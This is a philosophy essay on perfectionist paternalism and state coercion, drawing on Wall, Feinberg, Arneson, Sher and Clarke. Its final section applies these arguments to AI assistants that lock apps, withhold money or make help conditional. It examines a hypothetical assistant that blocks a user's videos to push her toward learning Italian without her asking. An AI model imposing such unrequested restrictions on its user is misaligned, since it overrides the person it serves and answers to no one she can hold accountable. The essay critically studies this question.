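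A perfectionist can reply that you can think someone has made a mistake and still regard him as your equal, since even very capable people make mistakes. In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, Grill (2010) imagines a calm, intelligent and well-informed woman about to cross a bridge. We have considered its durability more thoroughly than she has and firmly believe it is unsafe. Grill thinks we should stop her. We needn't think she is generally incompetent, and we would probably want her to do the same for us.

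The woman on the bridge wants to stay alive and is mistaken about the planks. The retired man has made no such mistake, and the state disagrees with him about what is worthwhile. But people can be wrong about values without being anyone's inferior, so the reply does weaken Quong's charge.

Even if coercing someone for his own good doesn't insult him, that doesn't explain why the person who is right should get to decide. A strong chess player watching your game may see that you're about to lose your queen and think no less of you for it, but she still has no right to move your piece. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing better than others to having authority over them the expert/boss fallacy. The retired man can drop the claim that the state has insulted him and object only that the decision was his to make.

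### Strains in the comparison with states

Arneson points out that countries have a right to act on delusions. If Mexico's lawful government based its domestic policies on demonstrably false theories, that wouldn't entitle the United States to send in troops. Yet Feinberg lets others stop a person whose choice isn't voluntary enough, perhaps because he has misunderstood the facts or is too upset to think. If personal sovereignty worked like national sovereignty, stopping him would violate it. Feinberg can abandon that part of the comparison, but then he needs some other reason for protecting only choices that are voluntary enough.

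Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is graver and harder to reverse. This is sensible, but it lets the size of the harm affect whether others may interfere, which a strict right was supposed to rule out. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, argues that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover cases of hard paternalism.

Feinberg's treatment of taxes is also puzzling. According to Arneson, Feinberg would let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking for smokers' own good. He thought criminal penalties were coercive in a different way. But if even a trivial interference violates sovereignty, a tax meant to improve people's habits would seem to violate it too.

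One difference between people and countries does help Feinberg. If a country sets out to kill some of its own people, outsiders may step in to protect them. But a person's organs and desires have no rights of their own, so nobody may coerce him on their behalf.

Pope reports that Feinberg himself, by the end of his four-volume work on the limits of the criminal law, had abandoned as too extreme the view that paternalistic reasons have no weight at all. He now thought they always counted for a little, though rarely enough to justify coercion. He compared this to saying that human beings weigh more than mice, which is generally true even though a very fat mouse might outweigh a very premature baby.

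### Gladiators

The American writer Irving Kristol asked liberals to consider two adults who freely agree to fight to the death in front of a crowd. He thought liberals knew such contests should be illegal but couldn't explain why if they relied on consent.

Wall can explain this because he denies that people have a right to consent to treatment this disrespectful. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein similarly argues that each gladiator, by authorizing his own death, reduces himself to a mere thing, as a slave would. But someone who enters a deadly contest for glory, or to leave a fortune to his children, hasn't obviously stopped running his own life.

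A defender of sovereignty could look for other reasons to ban the fight. Feinberg does this with contracts in which someone sells himself into slavery. He thinks a state can refuse to enforce them without judging what is good for the slave, because enforcement would involve manhunts, returning runaways in irons and prosecuting people who helped them. With gladiators, the reason might be that the spectacle harms the crowd. But Kristol could change his example to a fight in a locked barn with no audience, and many people would still want the police to stop it.

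Feinberg holds that a person's consent is both necessary and sufficient to make what others do to his body permissible. If gladiators who consent to fight to the death should still be stopped, we have a reason to doubt that consent is always sufficient, but no reason to doubt that it is necessary. A man may be unable to authorize someone to kill him and still be entitled to refuse a haircut.

Perfectionist coercion is imposed without the person's consent, so Wall's point about gladiators supports it only a little. The point could support laws against treating willing people badly, and perhaps a ban on casinos that exploit their customers, but not fining the customers, much less making them take a history class.

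### An amputation and a seat belt

A sixty-year-old woman with an infected leg will die unless surgeons amputate it. She understands this, has thought about it for days, and would rather die. Feinberg holds that her doctors may plead with her but may not operate against her will, because that would violate her sovereignty over her body.

That verdict is difficult for anyone who treats autonomy only as one good to weigh against others. With the operation she might live another twenty years and make thousands of decisions of her own. Grill notes that some philosophers try to avoid justifying forced surgery of this kind by discounting benefits that a person doesn't want. Suppose a year of life is worth 30 points, the forced operation takes away 40 points of autonomy, and unwanted benefits count for a twentieth of their value. The discount reduces the value of her twenty years from 600 points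 to 30, which is less than the 40 she would lose, so the operation should not be forced on her.

The same discount can also permit a seat-belt law. If the law gives the average driver five more weeks of life, worth about 3 points, and reduces his autonomy by 0.1 points, the discounted benefit of 0.15 exceeds the loss, so the law is permissible.

But suppose the patient is twenty and would live another sixty years. Her gain is 1,800 points, or 90 after the discount, so the surgeons may hold her down. She arguably also loses more, because she has to live with the result for longer, but she could also run her own life for those sixty years. It's very hard to believe that a competent adult's right to refuse surgery shrinks as her life expectancy grows. A right over one's body explains why it doesn't, and Wall can accept such a right, since he doesn't have to settle every question by adding up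 benefits.

Ethical independence is a less reliable protection for a patient who refuses an operation. Dworkin distinguished critical paternalism, which imposes a better life than the one a person wants, from volitional paternalism, which helps people get what they already want. Most seat-belt laws are easy to defend as volitional paternalism, since drivers want to live. But the patient may also want to live and be unable to face the operation. Forcing it on her would serve her own goal, so Dworkin would need a separate right over the body to protect her.

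The seat-belt fine is the hard case for Feinberg because he insists that personal sovereignty is all or nothing. A single foreign fishing boat violates a country's territory, and so does a squadron of fighter jets over its capital, though the jets are more serious. By the same reasoning, the state can't excuse a $50 fine because it is small.

Arneson calls it fanaticism to treat the right against being improved by force as absolute. Every right covers trivial cases, as the right against theft covers a spare shirt button, and he thinks a trivial infringement can be justified if enough is at stake. A seat-belt law interferes with a person's control over his life far less than a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice.

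Opponents of paternalism often defend laws that seem paternalistic on other grounds, such as the cost of treating accident victims. Feinberg looked for such grounds for requiring people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Arneson removes them one at a time by supposing that everyone knows the risk, that anyone without red clothing has to buy insurance covering the full cost of an injury, and that hunters feel no guilt about accidents. He still thinks the law is sensible.

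The legal scholar Donald Regan suggested instead that a motorcyclist whose accident makes her more prudent is a different person afterward, so a helmet law protects the later person from someone else's recklessness. Feinberg replied that she keeps her name, her marriage and her debts, so she is the same person who has become more careful.

Feinberg mentions a better solution for liberals who don't want to contest seat belt laws. They could limit sovereignty to the most important life decisions and protect those absolutely. The decision to wear a seat belt would then fall outside a person's sovereignty, and nobody would have to describe a fine for not wearing one as a small violation of an absolute right.

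### Rights over the large decisions

Wall's position is fairly close to this boundary. He rejects the idea that everyone has an equal right to be free, partly because it is too indeterminate. But he defends significant rights to do wrong, which limit what the state may do to improve the ethical environment. In the *Introduction* to *Enforcing Morality*, Wall (2023) gives the example of people who may have a right to say false or offensive things even though they shouldn't.

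Muñoz, reviewing Mark Osiel's book *The Right to Do Wrong* (2019), summarizes Jeremy Waldron's argument for a right to do wrong, which is that rights would hardly protect our autonomy if they covered only harmless choices, such as chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Wall appeals instead to the value of accommodating one another, and to the way general rights include more particular ones. A right to choose one's spouse plausibly includes a right to choose a bad one. A right to do wrong concerns what other people may do to stop you and leaves open whether you ought to go ahead, so the idea is less strange than it sounds, though some critics find it incoherent.

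This compromise is awkward for perfectionists because it protects decisions about careers, marriage, religion and which virtues to cultivate, which are the ones they have most to say about. It does allow coercion about seat belts, but hardly anyone needs a theory of the good life to defend that. A town that compels a man to sing for one evening takes little from him, but one that makes him spend ten years becoming musical has made a large decision on his behalf.

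A casino ban is a harder case. An evening at the slots isn't an important life decision for someone who goes twice a year, but the retired man who plays five days a week has chosen to spend his old age that way. Still, the ban doesn't choose a new life for him, so Wall could reasonably say that it leaves his right to make the large decisions intact. Wall could hardly say the same about the professional poker player, because the ban ends her career.

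The answer depends on whether we describe the retired man as choosing a machine or a way of life. A legislature that wanted the ban would naturally prefer to say he is choosing only a machine, which is one reason to want both good arguments and firm rights against officials.

### Strict conditions and gentler means

Some philosophers accept hard paternalism only under strict conditions. Pope gives seven, and a restriction has to meet all of them:

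1. There is strong evidence that it meets the other six.
2. It aims to protect the person from significant harm.
3. The person has little autonomy at stake in the conduct, or has a lot at stake but for irrational reasons.
4. No morally better and less restrictive alternative would work.
5. It is very likely to succeed.
6. It prevents more harm than it causes.
7. It restricts the person no more than necessary.

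A modest seat-belt fine could plausibly pass, because riding unbuckled matters little to most people's autonomy and can kill them. A perfectionist fine for the retired man would probably fail, because its defenders would have to show that a contented but unimpressive life is a significant harm and that the fine was very likely to improve it. South Africa's tobacco ban, which most smokers evaded, shows how hard it is to meet the requirement of likely success.

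The patient's case shows a weakness in the third condition. The operation would save her life, it would probably work, and no gentler treatment is available. Much of her autonomy is at stake, so her protection depends on whether her reasons are irrational. A surgeon who can't imagine preferring death to life with one leg may well think they are irrational. Pope's demand for strong evidence would restrain the surgeon, but a right to refuse would protect her without requiring her to defend her reasons.

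Other perfectionists reject threats altogether. The political philosopher Joseph Chan proposed a moderate perfectionism that relies on widely accepted judgments about what is good and doesn't rank whole ways of life. Mang (2013) develops this view in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*. The state may spend tax money on art or on discouraging drug addiction, but it should not use directly coercive measures, which for Mang include compulsory education. He accepts that taxation is coercive but thinks citizens' welfare justifies it.

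Mang also weakens the judgments themselves. He would have the state claim only that, for most people if not all, relationships are good and hard-drug addiction is bad. This allows for a hermit who is better off alone, or a novelist who does her best work on drugs. Such judgments suit subsidies better than bans, because the hermit loses only a few dollars in tax to a community center he never visits, while a drug ban could prevent the novelist from doing her best work.

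Mang's stated reason for avoiding direct coercion, though, is that most of it is counterproductive and less effective than gentler measures. This reason holds only as long as the evidence supports it. If a government found that a fine reliably led idle people to take up gardening and enjoy it, a moderate perfectionist would have to decide whether those people had a right to stay idle.

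## Whether anyone can be trusted with the power

Suppose idle people have no right to stay idle, and a fine would get many of them gardening. Somebody still has to choose gardening over chess, set the fine and send officers after people who don't pay. A person could accept every argument so far for perfectionist coercion and still not want any actual government to have this power.

One danger is that officials will be wrong about what is good, or will use it as a pretext. An official who jails people for skipping the services of a false religion has damaged their lives for nothing. Another danger remains even if officials are honest and correct. If the religion is true, and missing its services badly impairs a life, an official who wants people to have good lives may have a strong reason to force them to attend. Better-informed officials would reduce the first danger but might make the second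 worse.

### Sher on neutrality as a protective device

A state needs great wealth and a near-monopoly on force to keep the peace and provide services. Rulers can abuse both to silence critics, stay in office and protect unjust privileges. In *Prophylactic neutrality*, Sher (1997) considers the argument that, because of this danger, no government can be trusted to promote its citizens' good. Someone who accepts this argument can favor neutrality purely as a precaution, without thinking that promoting the good is wrong in itself.

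Neutrality works as a precaution by removing one motive for oppression. Officials in a neutral state can't lock people up to save their souls. But in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager*, Clarke (2012) notes Sher's point that they can still do it in the name of prosperity or state security, or without giving any justification. So neutrality can lower the risk of oppression but can't remove it.

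Sher thinks legal rights protect citizens better than state neutrality does. If courts reliably enforce rights to speak, worship and criticize the government, citizens are safe from the most dangerous abuses and would gain little more from neutrality. Legislators could then judge an arts subsidy on its merits, as they judge other policies.

A defender of neutrality might reply that legal rights protect people by making the state neutral. Freedom of expression, for instance, stops officials from suppressing books whose ideals they dislike. Sher answers that people in the United States have extensive legal rights even though governments there fund the arts, protect the environment and regulate public obscenity, all in the name of the good. He concludes that people can have adequate protection without a neutral state.

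### A neutral core

Clarke objects that a state can be neutral about some matters and not others. Rawls required neutrality about constitutional essentials and basic justice but not about much ordinary legislation, and the political philosopher Brian Barry held a similar view. Clarke calls this core neutrality. Under it, a government couldn't establish an official religion or have public schools teach it, but a town could vote to display a nativity scene in its square. American arts funding may show only that the United States isn't neutral outside the core, and the rights that protect Americans from oppression are the core.

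This is a good reply to Sher's example, but it doesn't establish that neutrality is what protects Americans. The reply also depends on where the core ends. If the core includes only constitutional essentials, a $50 fine for gambling probably falls outside it, so core neutrality gives no reason to oppose the fine. Clarke suggests that the core could instead include everything coercive. The fine would then fall inside it, but so would the obscenity laws Sher mentions. The United States would then not count as neutral at its core, and Sher could say again that Americans have been safe enough without neutrality.

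A right can also protect people whatever reasons its supporters had for adopting it. John Locke thought forcing people into religion was pointless, because devotion requires inner conviction, which force can't produce. A perfectionist who agreed with Locke could vote for freedom of worship alongside a neutralist who had no opinion about devotion, and judges could enforce the right the same way for both.

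Sher can therefore allow that legal rights have something to do with neutrality, but he still has to show that officials who reject neutrality will keep respecting those rights. This is a weakness in his position. A politician who believes that freedom of worship keeps thousands of people from a good life has a motive to weaken it, and may get to appoint the judges who enforce it.

### The reverse Pascal's wager

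In his own argument for neutrality, Clarke sets aside the familiar worry about fanatics with false beliefs and asks what might happen if the state pursued true ideals. Besides the case of a God who requires worship, he imagines discovering that sex is worthwhile only when aimed at reproduction. If worthwhile sex were important enough to a good life, a perfectionist state might be justified in interfering with people who had any other kind.

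Sher thinks such fears are exaggerated because few people in Western societies believe that the wicked spend eternity in hell, and even passionate believers in an ideal can usually moderate their demands. He also thinks the good has many parts, including autonomy and happiness, which count against oppressing people. In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) similarly observes that some versions of perfectionism have been illiberal while others have favored individual freedom, depending largely on which goods they include.

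Clarke accepts that a perfectionist state need not oppress anyone if Sher is right about the good. But philosophers haven't settled the truth about religion, sex or the importance of autonomy, so the good may turn out to be what Clarke calls "oppressive", meaning it would motivate oppression.

Clarke responds to this uncertainty by reversing Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because they lose everything if they wrongly disbelieve but little if they wrongly believe. Clarke instead bets against letting religion, or any other ideal of the good life, guide the state.

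| | The good is oppressive | The good is not oppressive |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectionist state | The state may oppress people for the sake of the good | Oppression is less likely, and people gain from perfectionist policies |
| Neutral state | Oppression is less likely, because the state doesn't act on the good | Oppression is equally unlikely, but people miss the gains from perfectionist policies |

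Clarke thinks those gains are worth giving up to avoid the danger of oppression. He adds that a common objection to Pascal's wager, that people can't simply decide to believe in God, doesn't apply to his own, because a society can decide to have neutral institutions.

The table leaves out an important harm, though. Clarke says that an oppressive good won't matter in a neutral state because the state won't be guided by it, but it will still matter to the citizens. An oppressive good is by hypothesis so important to their lives that it outweighs letting them choose, and in a neutral state many of them will go without it. If God does require worship, a neutral state won't force people to worship, but those who don't will have badly impaired lives.

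Clarke could say that oppression is wrong even when it benefits its victims overall. Many people would agree, and a right against being forced to worship would explain why. But a perfectionist can accept this right too. A state that respected such rights while promoting the good wouldn't force anyone to worship, whatever the truth about God. Clarke doesn't explore why oppression is bad, and remarks that defending it would be a bold move for perfectionists like Sher, but they don't have to defend it if they accept such rights.

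The wager is more convincing if we include the danger that Clarke set aside. When the state forces people to serve a false ideal, they suffer oppression without gaining any compensating good, so they would be better off under neutrality.

### How much risk is too much

Clarke says his argument succeeds if a perfectionist state is more likely to oppress people than a neutral one. He thinks this must be true, because a perfectionist state can act on every reason a neutral state can act on, and on others as well.

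A state that can act on more reasons won't necessarily be more oppressive, since some of those reasons may favor restraint. A government that considers self-direction a great good has a reason to leave people alone that a strictly neutral government lacks. Clarke considers this reply and answers that other parts of the good may encourage oppression, so we can't be sure of the overall effect. That is true, but it doesn't show that a perfectionist state is more dangerous. The history of religious persecution is probably better evidence for Clarke's claim than the number of reasons a state can act on.

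Even if a perfectionist state is more dangerous than a neutral one, that alone doesn't justify betting on neutrality. A standing army makes a military coup more likely, but most countries keep one because they think the protection is worth the risk. To justify the bet, the added probability of oppression multiplied by the harm it would do has to be greater than the benefits that neutrality gives up.

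Suppose perfectionist policies would bring a country benefits worth 10 points, and oppression would do it 1,000 points of harm. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that the good is oppressive. A neutral state has a 5 percent chance of oppressing people whether or not the good is oppressive. A perfectionist state has a 25 percent chance if the good is oppressive and a 5 percent chance otherwise. Perfectionism therefore adds 2 percentage points to the overall risk (10 percent of the 20-percentage-point difference). The expected loss from this added risk is 20 points, which outweighs the benefit of 10, so the country should choose neutrality.

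Now suppose the country has strong legal rights. If the good is oppressive, the chance of oppression is 6 percent in a perfectionist state and 1 percent in a neutral one. Otherwise, it is 1 percent in both. Perfectionism now adds only half a percentage point to the risk, so the expected loss falls to 5 points, and the country is better off keeping its perfectionist policies.

With these values, the two choices are equally good when the added risk is 1 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and modest changes can reverse the result. If oppression would mean a loss of 3,000 points, neutrality is the better choice even with strong legal rights, because an added risk of half a percent is then an expected loss of 15 points.

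Pascal could ignore such details because he was offering an eternity in heaven, and even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Clarke can't similarly treat oppression as infinitely bad, because a country would then have to give up everything that made oppression even slightly more likely, probably including its army.

The calculation also treats perfectionist policies as a single package, although an opera subsidy is much less dangerous than a police raid. Suppose that in the country with strong rights, subsidies account for 8 of the 10 points of benefit and 1 of the 5 points of expected loss. Coercion then accounts for 2 points of benefit and 4 of expected loss. The package is worth having, but the country would do even better to keep the subsidies and drop the coercion. Sher could therefore win the argument about neutrality without showing that the state should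 force anyone to live better.

### Mistakes that are hard to notice

Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference with purely personal conduct was that the public would probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on perfectionism distinguishes local from global versions of this worry. A local version might be that a particular government has false beliefs about the good. Every serious writer on politics accepts some worries of this kind. The global version is that states in general can't promote the good competently. Perfectionists reply that if so, states may not be able to enforce justice competently either.

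The comparison with justice helps perfectionists less than it seems to. If a state stops enforcing justice because it does so badly, burglars will take advantage, whereas if it stops fining gamblers, their families and friends can still try to interest them in something else. Governments also find out about failures of justice more easily. A burglary victim calls the police, but a man the state has steered away from a life that suited him may never know what he missed. As the research on compulsory measures showed, governments seldom collect the information that would reveal such a mistake.

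Clarke has also argued that restricting people's freedom for their own good can be justified only if they have sound reasons to trust the authority that does it. According to a review of his book in E-International Relations, he thinks the restriction gives them a reason not to. This isn't always true, since someone can trust a bank that won't trust them with a loan. But a government that discounts people's opinions about how to live will probably also discount their complaints about its interference, and those complaints may be its best chance of finding out that it was wrong.

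### Clumsy tools

Wall takes these practical problems seriously. He describes the criminal law as expensive, "liable to mistake and abuse," and certain to treat convicted offenders harshly. His book's last chapter, *Pragmatism and the Perils of Enforcement* (Wall, 2023), discusses overcriminalization, the problem of having too many criminal laws. His own project may seem especially prone to this problem. Almost anything people do in public could affect a society's ethical environment, so a legislature that wanted to improve that environment could always find more to ban.

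This problem leads Wall to look for alternatives to the criminal law and to compare legal enforcement with social pressure. Social pressure costs the state nothing, but it isn't always gentler. A gambler's punishment ends once he pays a $50 fine, but if his whole village shuns him, he has no trial or appeal, and the punishment has no set end.

Laws can also produce the opposite of what legislators want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the limits of law gives the example of stiff penalties for street violence, which may make offenders more violent if they expect severe punishment anyway. A law that sets minimum standards for rented homes may lead owners to take them off the market. Some people may even commit a crime because it is forbidden. Such failures can be hard to reverse. If a casino ban allows criminal gangs to take over the trade, repealing the ban may not get rid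 of the gangs.

These problems can affect any law, but Hurka complains specifically that coercion is a clumsy way to promote objective goods. A threat can keep a man away from slot machines much more reliably than it can interest him in anything else.

According to Sládeček, Hurka accepts mild coercion when it brings a person a greater good than they would otherwise have had. Sládeček points out that some common examples of mild coercion, such as limits on smoking in public places and taxes on alcohol, are meant to prevent harm, and nearly all liberals accept them for that reason. If these measures work well, that is some evidence that mild coercion can change behavior, but not that officials are good at judging which lives are worthwhile.

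### Rejecting the ban without using the power

A defender of perfectionist coercion can accept all these warnings and still deny that such coercion is wrong in principle. Wall says that if Mill was right about how often the public interferes wrongly, the law should leave purely personal conduct alone. It might even be good strategy never to make an exception. But Mill's claim would show only that interference is inadvisable.

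Wall illustrates the difference with a proposal to criminalize the use or sale of cocaine. One legislator might vote against it because the harm principle rules it out, and another because enforcement would cost more than it was worth. If enforcement became much cheaper and more effective, only the second would have a reason to reconsider.

Some defend the harm principle as a rule without exceptions that does the most good in the long run. Wall replies that officials are more prone to error in some societies than in others, so a policy that is wise in most societies shouldn't become a fundamental principle for all of them. He also opposes limiting principles to cases where officials will apply them well, because officials would then have less responsibility to apply a sound principle the more inclined they were to misapply it, and a government could escape its duties through corruption.

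Wall is right that a practical warning differs from a moral principle. But if the warning allows exceptions for competent governments, somebody has to decide which governments are competent. Each government will usually judge its own case, and the worst ones may be the most confident. A perfectionist who recognizes this might support a constitutional ban on coercing people for the sake of objective goods, even if she doesn't think such coercion is always wrong. The encyclopedia article on perfectionism describes a more extreme possibility it calls self-effacing perfectionism, in which the state would best promote the good if none of its officials believed in perfectionism.

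How much coercion a perfectionist can defend depends on the country. A sensible perfectionist, like Mill, would oppose every law that coerces people toward valuable ways of life if the police take bribes and the courts obey the president. She could defend particular measures in a country with honest officials and a free press. Wall thinks lawmakers can only act on their own beliefs about morality, so they should want open debate and other conditions that let others correct them.

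He recommends a comparative and piecemeal approach to the practical problems. According to Arneson's review, Wall gives reasons to hope that the benefits of trying to improve the ethical environment will often outweigh the drawbacks. That hope seems more reasonable for a music school than for a fine, because people can ignore a music school that turns out to be a mistake.

To justify fining the retired man at the slots, officials would have to be right that he is wasting his time, that the fine would lead him to something better, and that no gentler measure would work as well. If they have an 80 percent chance of being right about each, and the judgments are independent, they have only about a 51 percent chance of being right about all three, which is a poor basis for punishing someone who has harmed nobody.

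A legislature that still wanted to try could start with shorter opening hours and a cheap fishing club, and see whether he went to the club. If it later added a fine, it could keep the amount small, rule out prison for people who don't pay, and have the law expire after three years. Before renewing the law, legislators would have to ask the people fined how they were spending their time.

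## What the arguments would permit to AI systems that control users' options

AI assistants now handle people's devices, calendars and payments, so the companies that make them can restrict people in ways that would be impractical for any government. A state would need a statute, officers and courts to fine the retired man at the slots, while a company whose software ran his phone could close his gambling app immediately. Wall, Sher and Arneson wrote about states, so applying their arguments to software goes beyond anything they said.

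### Locks, money and conditional help

A system with enough access to a person's affairs could lock one of her apps, which is closer to force than to a threat because she can't open it. It could withhold money it manages for her. It could also make its help conditional on her conduct, for example by booking her train tickets only after she has gone for a run.

AI systems can already control some of their users' options. Overlord, an app whose founders call it "an AI agent to replace self-control," can block apps on phones and computers, charge its users money and text their friends. Under one of the company's sample rules, a user loses $5 for entering the gym and not sending a photo showing ten minutes of cardio. Users write these rules for themselves, but similar software could enforce someone else's rules.

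Not every refusal by an AI system is coercive. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an assistant that won't buy meat because its rules forbid it. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the store herself, nobody has coerced her, just as a supermarket doesn't coerce its customers by selling only vegan food. But if the assistant has become the standard way to shop, and she can't get meat without great trouble, the refusal may be coercive. On this account, whoever sets the rules is the coercer, and the AI is only the means. Steingrüber and Baum compare this to an abusive relationship in which one person limits what the other can do with her bank account.

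How easily a user can get around an assistant's refusal depends on what the assistant controls. If it won't order a steak, she can keep the assistant and buy one from a butcher. If it locks a video app on her only phone, she has to get rid of the assistant to use the app, which may be hard once it holds the passwords to forty accounts and pays her rent. So the same assistant may be coercing her when it locks the app, even though it merely declines a request when it won't order the steak.

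Whether a system is offering conditional help depends on whose resources it is withholding. In Wall's example, the friend who threatens to stop paying your rent would be keeping his own money. An assistant that freezes a user's wages until she behaves is withholding money that belongs to her, so the freeze is closer to a fine than to a withdrawn favor.

Leaving may also get harder over time. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) compared ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. Software that served its users' interests lasted better where institutions kept formal channels for challenging decisions. Where companies owned the infrastructure and set standards privately, these alternatives declined and were hard to restore. Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern forming with AI agents, because an industry-governed body is already deciding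 what agents will be able to do.

### Restraints that people choose

Some people already use software to restrain themselves. LOCKR lets users choose which apps to block. To open a blocked app, the user has to give a reason, which an AI coach evaluates. The coach then allows an amount of time that depends on the strictness the user has set. Accountable Ai blocks chosen apps when a user misses a deadline, and unlocks them once it accepts a photo or text as proof that she has met her goal. Fortune (2026) describes a simpler device called Brick, which unlocks apps when the owner taps her phone on it.

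These users resemble gamblers who sign self-exclusion agreements. The software serves goals they already have, so nobody needs a theory of objective goods to defend it.

Such tools can change behavior. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a review which found that strong lockouts work better than notifications, although rigid ones often frustrate users. It also cites a field experiment with 280 people in which a short wait before an app opened, with an option to cancel, cut openings by 57 percent over six weeks. The delay removed no options. But the figure measures only how often people opened the apps, and a perfectionist would want to know what they did instead.

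Several writers on AI paternalism would stop at gentle measures like this. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer an opt-in assistant that aims at users' long-term well-being and will say things they don't want to hear. One of its principles would be to avoid paternalism. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) considers a user who wants to share her brain data with a recipient that the AI system rates as untrustworthy. It suggests that the system warn her or propose something less invasive, and then comply if she understands the risk. A soft paternalist would treat the man at Mill's damaged bridge in much the same way.

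*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would let an assistant refuse some egregious requests, as an adviser with a duty to put the client first might. But it would have the assistant give users information that could harm them, such as facts about vaping, because the assistant shouldn't be a moral authority.

The nudge theorist Cass Sunstein defends AI "choice engines," which help consumers overcome ignorance and bias while leaving them largely free to choose. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he says the engines might also require consumers to take account of harm they do to other people. Since this requirement would protect others, it doesn't support forcing people to improve themselves.

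Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that a choice engine might be right so often that people would stop wanting to override it, even with every option still open. Some people already defer to AI about how to live. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which users asked an AI system whether their spending, gaming or social media habits were okay and, without being coerced, often adopted its verdicts as their own standards. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) points out that a person may be entirely satisfied after gradually handing over her judgment, so her consent doesn't show that she is running her own life. The paper recommends asking whether she had real alternatives and could have disagreed.

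People are warier when software acts entirely on its own. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) found that 305 participants responding to 23 everyday situations broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action, even though they didn't always think it reduced their autonomy. Perhaps some of them cared more about who made the decision than about what they lost, as Feinberg would expect. One participant in *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, lets hers order takeout freely but requires it to ask for her confirmation at the end.

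### Blocking videos to make room for Italian

The defenses of perfectionist coercion matter most when the user hasn't asked for the restriction. Suppose an assistant manages a bookkeeper's phone and spending. She enjoys watching short videos for ninety minutes every evening. The assistant's developer designed it to steer users toward better lives, so it blocks the videos from seven to nine to give her time to learn Italian, though she has never said she wants to learn a language. It also won't pay for any other video service.

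None of the philosophers offers a test for such a block. But their defenses, together with the objections they take seriously, suggest that it should meet these conditions:

1. It promotes something really worthwhile.
2. It closes no vital option.
3. It leaves the person good alternatives that appeal to her.
4. Its benefits exceed its costs, and no gentler measure would do as well.
5. It distributes gains and losses fairly, with particular concern for people who are badly off.
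6. It respects rights that protect people even from improvements.
7. Whoever imposes it has the authority to do so and answers to the people it restricts.

Nearly any perfectionist would consider learning Italian worthwhile. But blocking the videos doesn't teach her Italian, and she may watch television instead. The company could unlock the videos only after she finishes a lesson, but then it would have to be right that she should take up Italian rather than the guitar. And if the strong version of the endorsement constraint is true, lessons she always despises would do her no good.

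Short videos aren't a vital option for the bookkeeper, but they might be for a woman who bakes wedding cakes and finds her customers by posting clips. If the company knew only how many minutes each woman spent in the app, it could easily mistake the baker's work for idleness.

The bookkeeper can still read, listen to music or call her friends, so she probably has enough good alternatives. She would lose more if her friends mostly kept in touch by sending one another clips. If the company kept blocking whatever she turned to next, until only Italian was left, it would clearly fail the third condition.

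Suppose the company blocks videos for 1,000 contented users. Two hundred take up a language and gain 10 points of well-being each, while the other 800 lose 1 point each in fun and good temper, for a net gain of 1,200 points. Now suppose that with a ten-second delay instead, only 150 people take up a language, but the other 850 lose just 0.2 points each. The net gain is 1,330 points, so the delay is better than the block even though fewer people take up a language. These numbers are invented, but a company that hadn't tried the delay couldn't claim that the block was necessary. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) notes that overly restrictive AI responses also drive people to disengage or find ways around them.

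Arneson's fairness argument would favor the block if it mostly helped people who choose badly and have worse lives as a result. Software could spare everyone else by applying the block only to these people, but the insult would then be aimed at them individually. If the company sold an unrestricted version for $15 a month, the block would mainly affect people who couldn't afford that version.

Wall's rights are most likely to protect large life decisions, and two hours without videos is hardly one of them. Feinberg would still say that the company has violated her sovereignty. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarizes an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Parry that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies and property. If he is right, the company may wrong her by improving her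 life without her permission. Her case about the money is simpler, because the money is hers and the company is stopping her from spending it on something legal.

The block is hardest to defend on the question of authority. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and who is accountable to whom if such a system fails. In the bookkeeper's case, the company has appointed itself to define flourishing, and she can't vote its managers out.

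### Better knowledge and cheaper enforcement

Software could nevertheless avoid some of the problems with a casino ban. Wall thinks we should ask how well a society provides options for each member individually. Legislators can't do this for millions of strangers, but a company with detailed records of what a person does each day might come closer. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a method for inferring people's motivations from such records. A company that used a similar method might discover that the baker's clips bring in orders, and exempt her from the block.

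But the company could know what motivates a person and still be wrong about what would be good for her. The bookkeeper's records show how she spends her evenings, and perhaps why, but not whether she would have come to love Italian.

Gathering the data also has drawbacks. *Behavior Latticing* warns that people may feel uncomfortable about how much a system can infer about them, especially if its conclusions sound critical, and that AI outputs often sound authoritative even when they rest on subjective judgments. A user who reads that her evenings "lack meaningful growth" may not realize that somebody decided what counts as growth.

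AI systems would change enforcement even more than knowledge. A lock on one app from seven to nine comes close to the narrowly targeted penalty that Raz thought nobody could design. If the assistant controlled the whole phone, the lock would also be harder to evade than South Africa's cigarette ban. But Raz's objection that coercion subjects one person to another's will would still apply.

The cost of enforcement has also protected people, though. No police force would send an officer every evening to check whether a bookkeeper was studying. A company could add a hundred small rules at almost no expense, each harmless enough by itself, and end up controlling most of her day. Locks are also harder to defy than fines. A gambler can decide that an evening at the machines is worth a $50 fine, but the bookkeeper has no such choice if the app won't open.

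### A company in place of a legislature

Wall assumes a democracy when he holds citizens jointly responsible for the framework in which gamblers choose. The bookkeeper and her fellow users didn't create the company's framework together, and they can't repeal it. The company is responsible for what it built. So if it also runs a video app that keeps people watching longer than they intend, it has a good reason to fix the app, but that doesn't give it a mandate to choose their hobbies.

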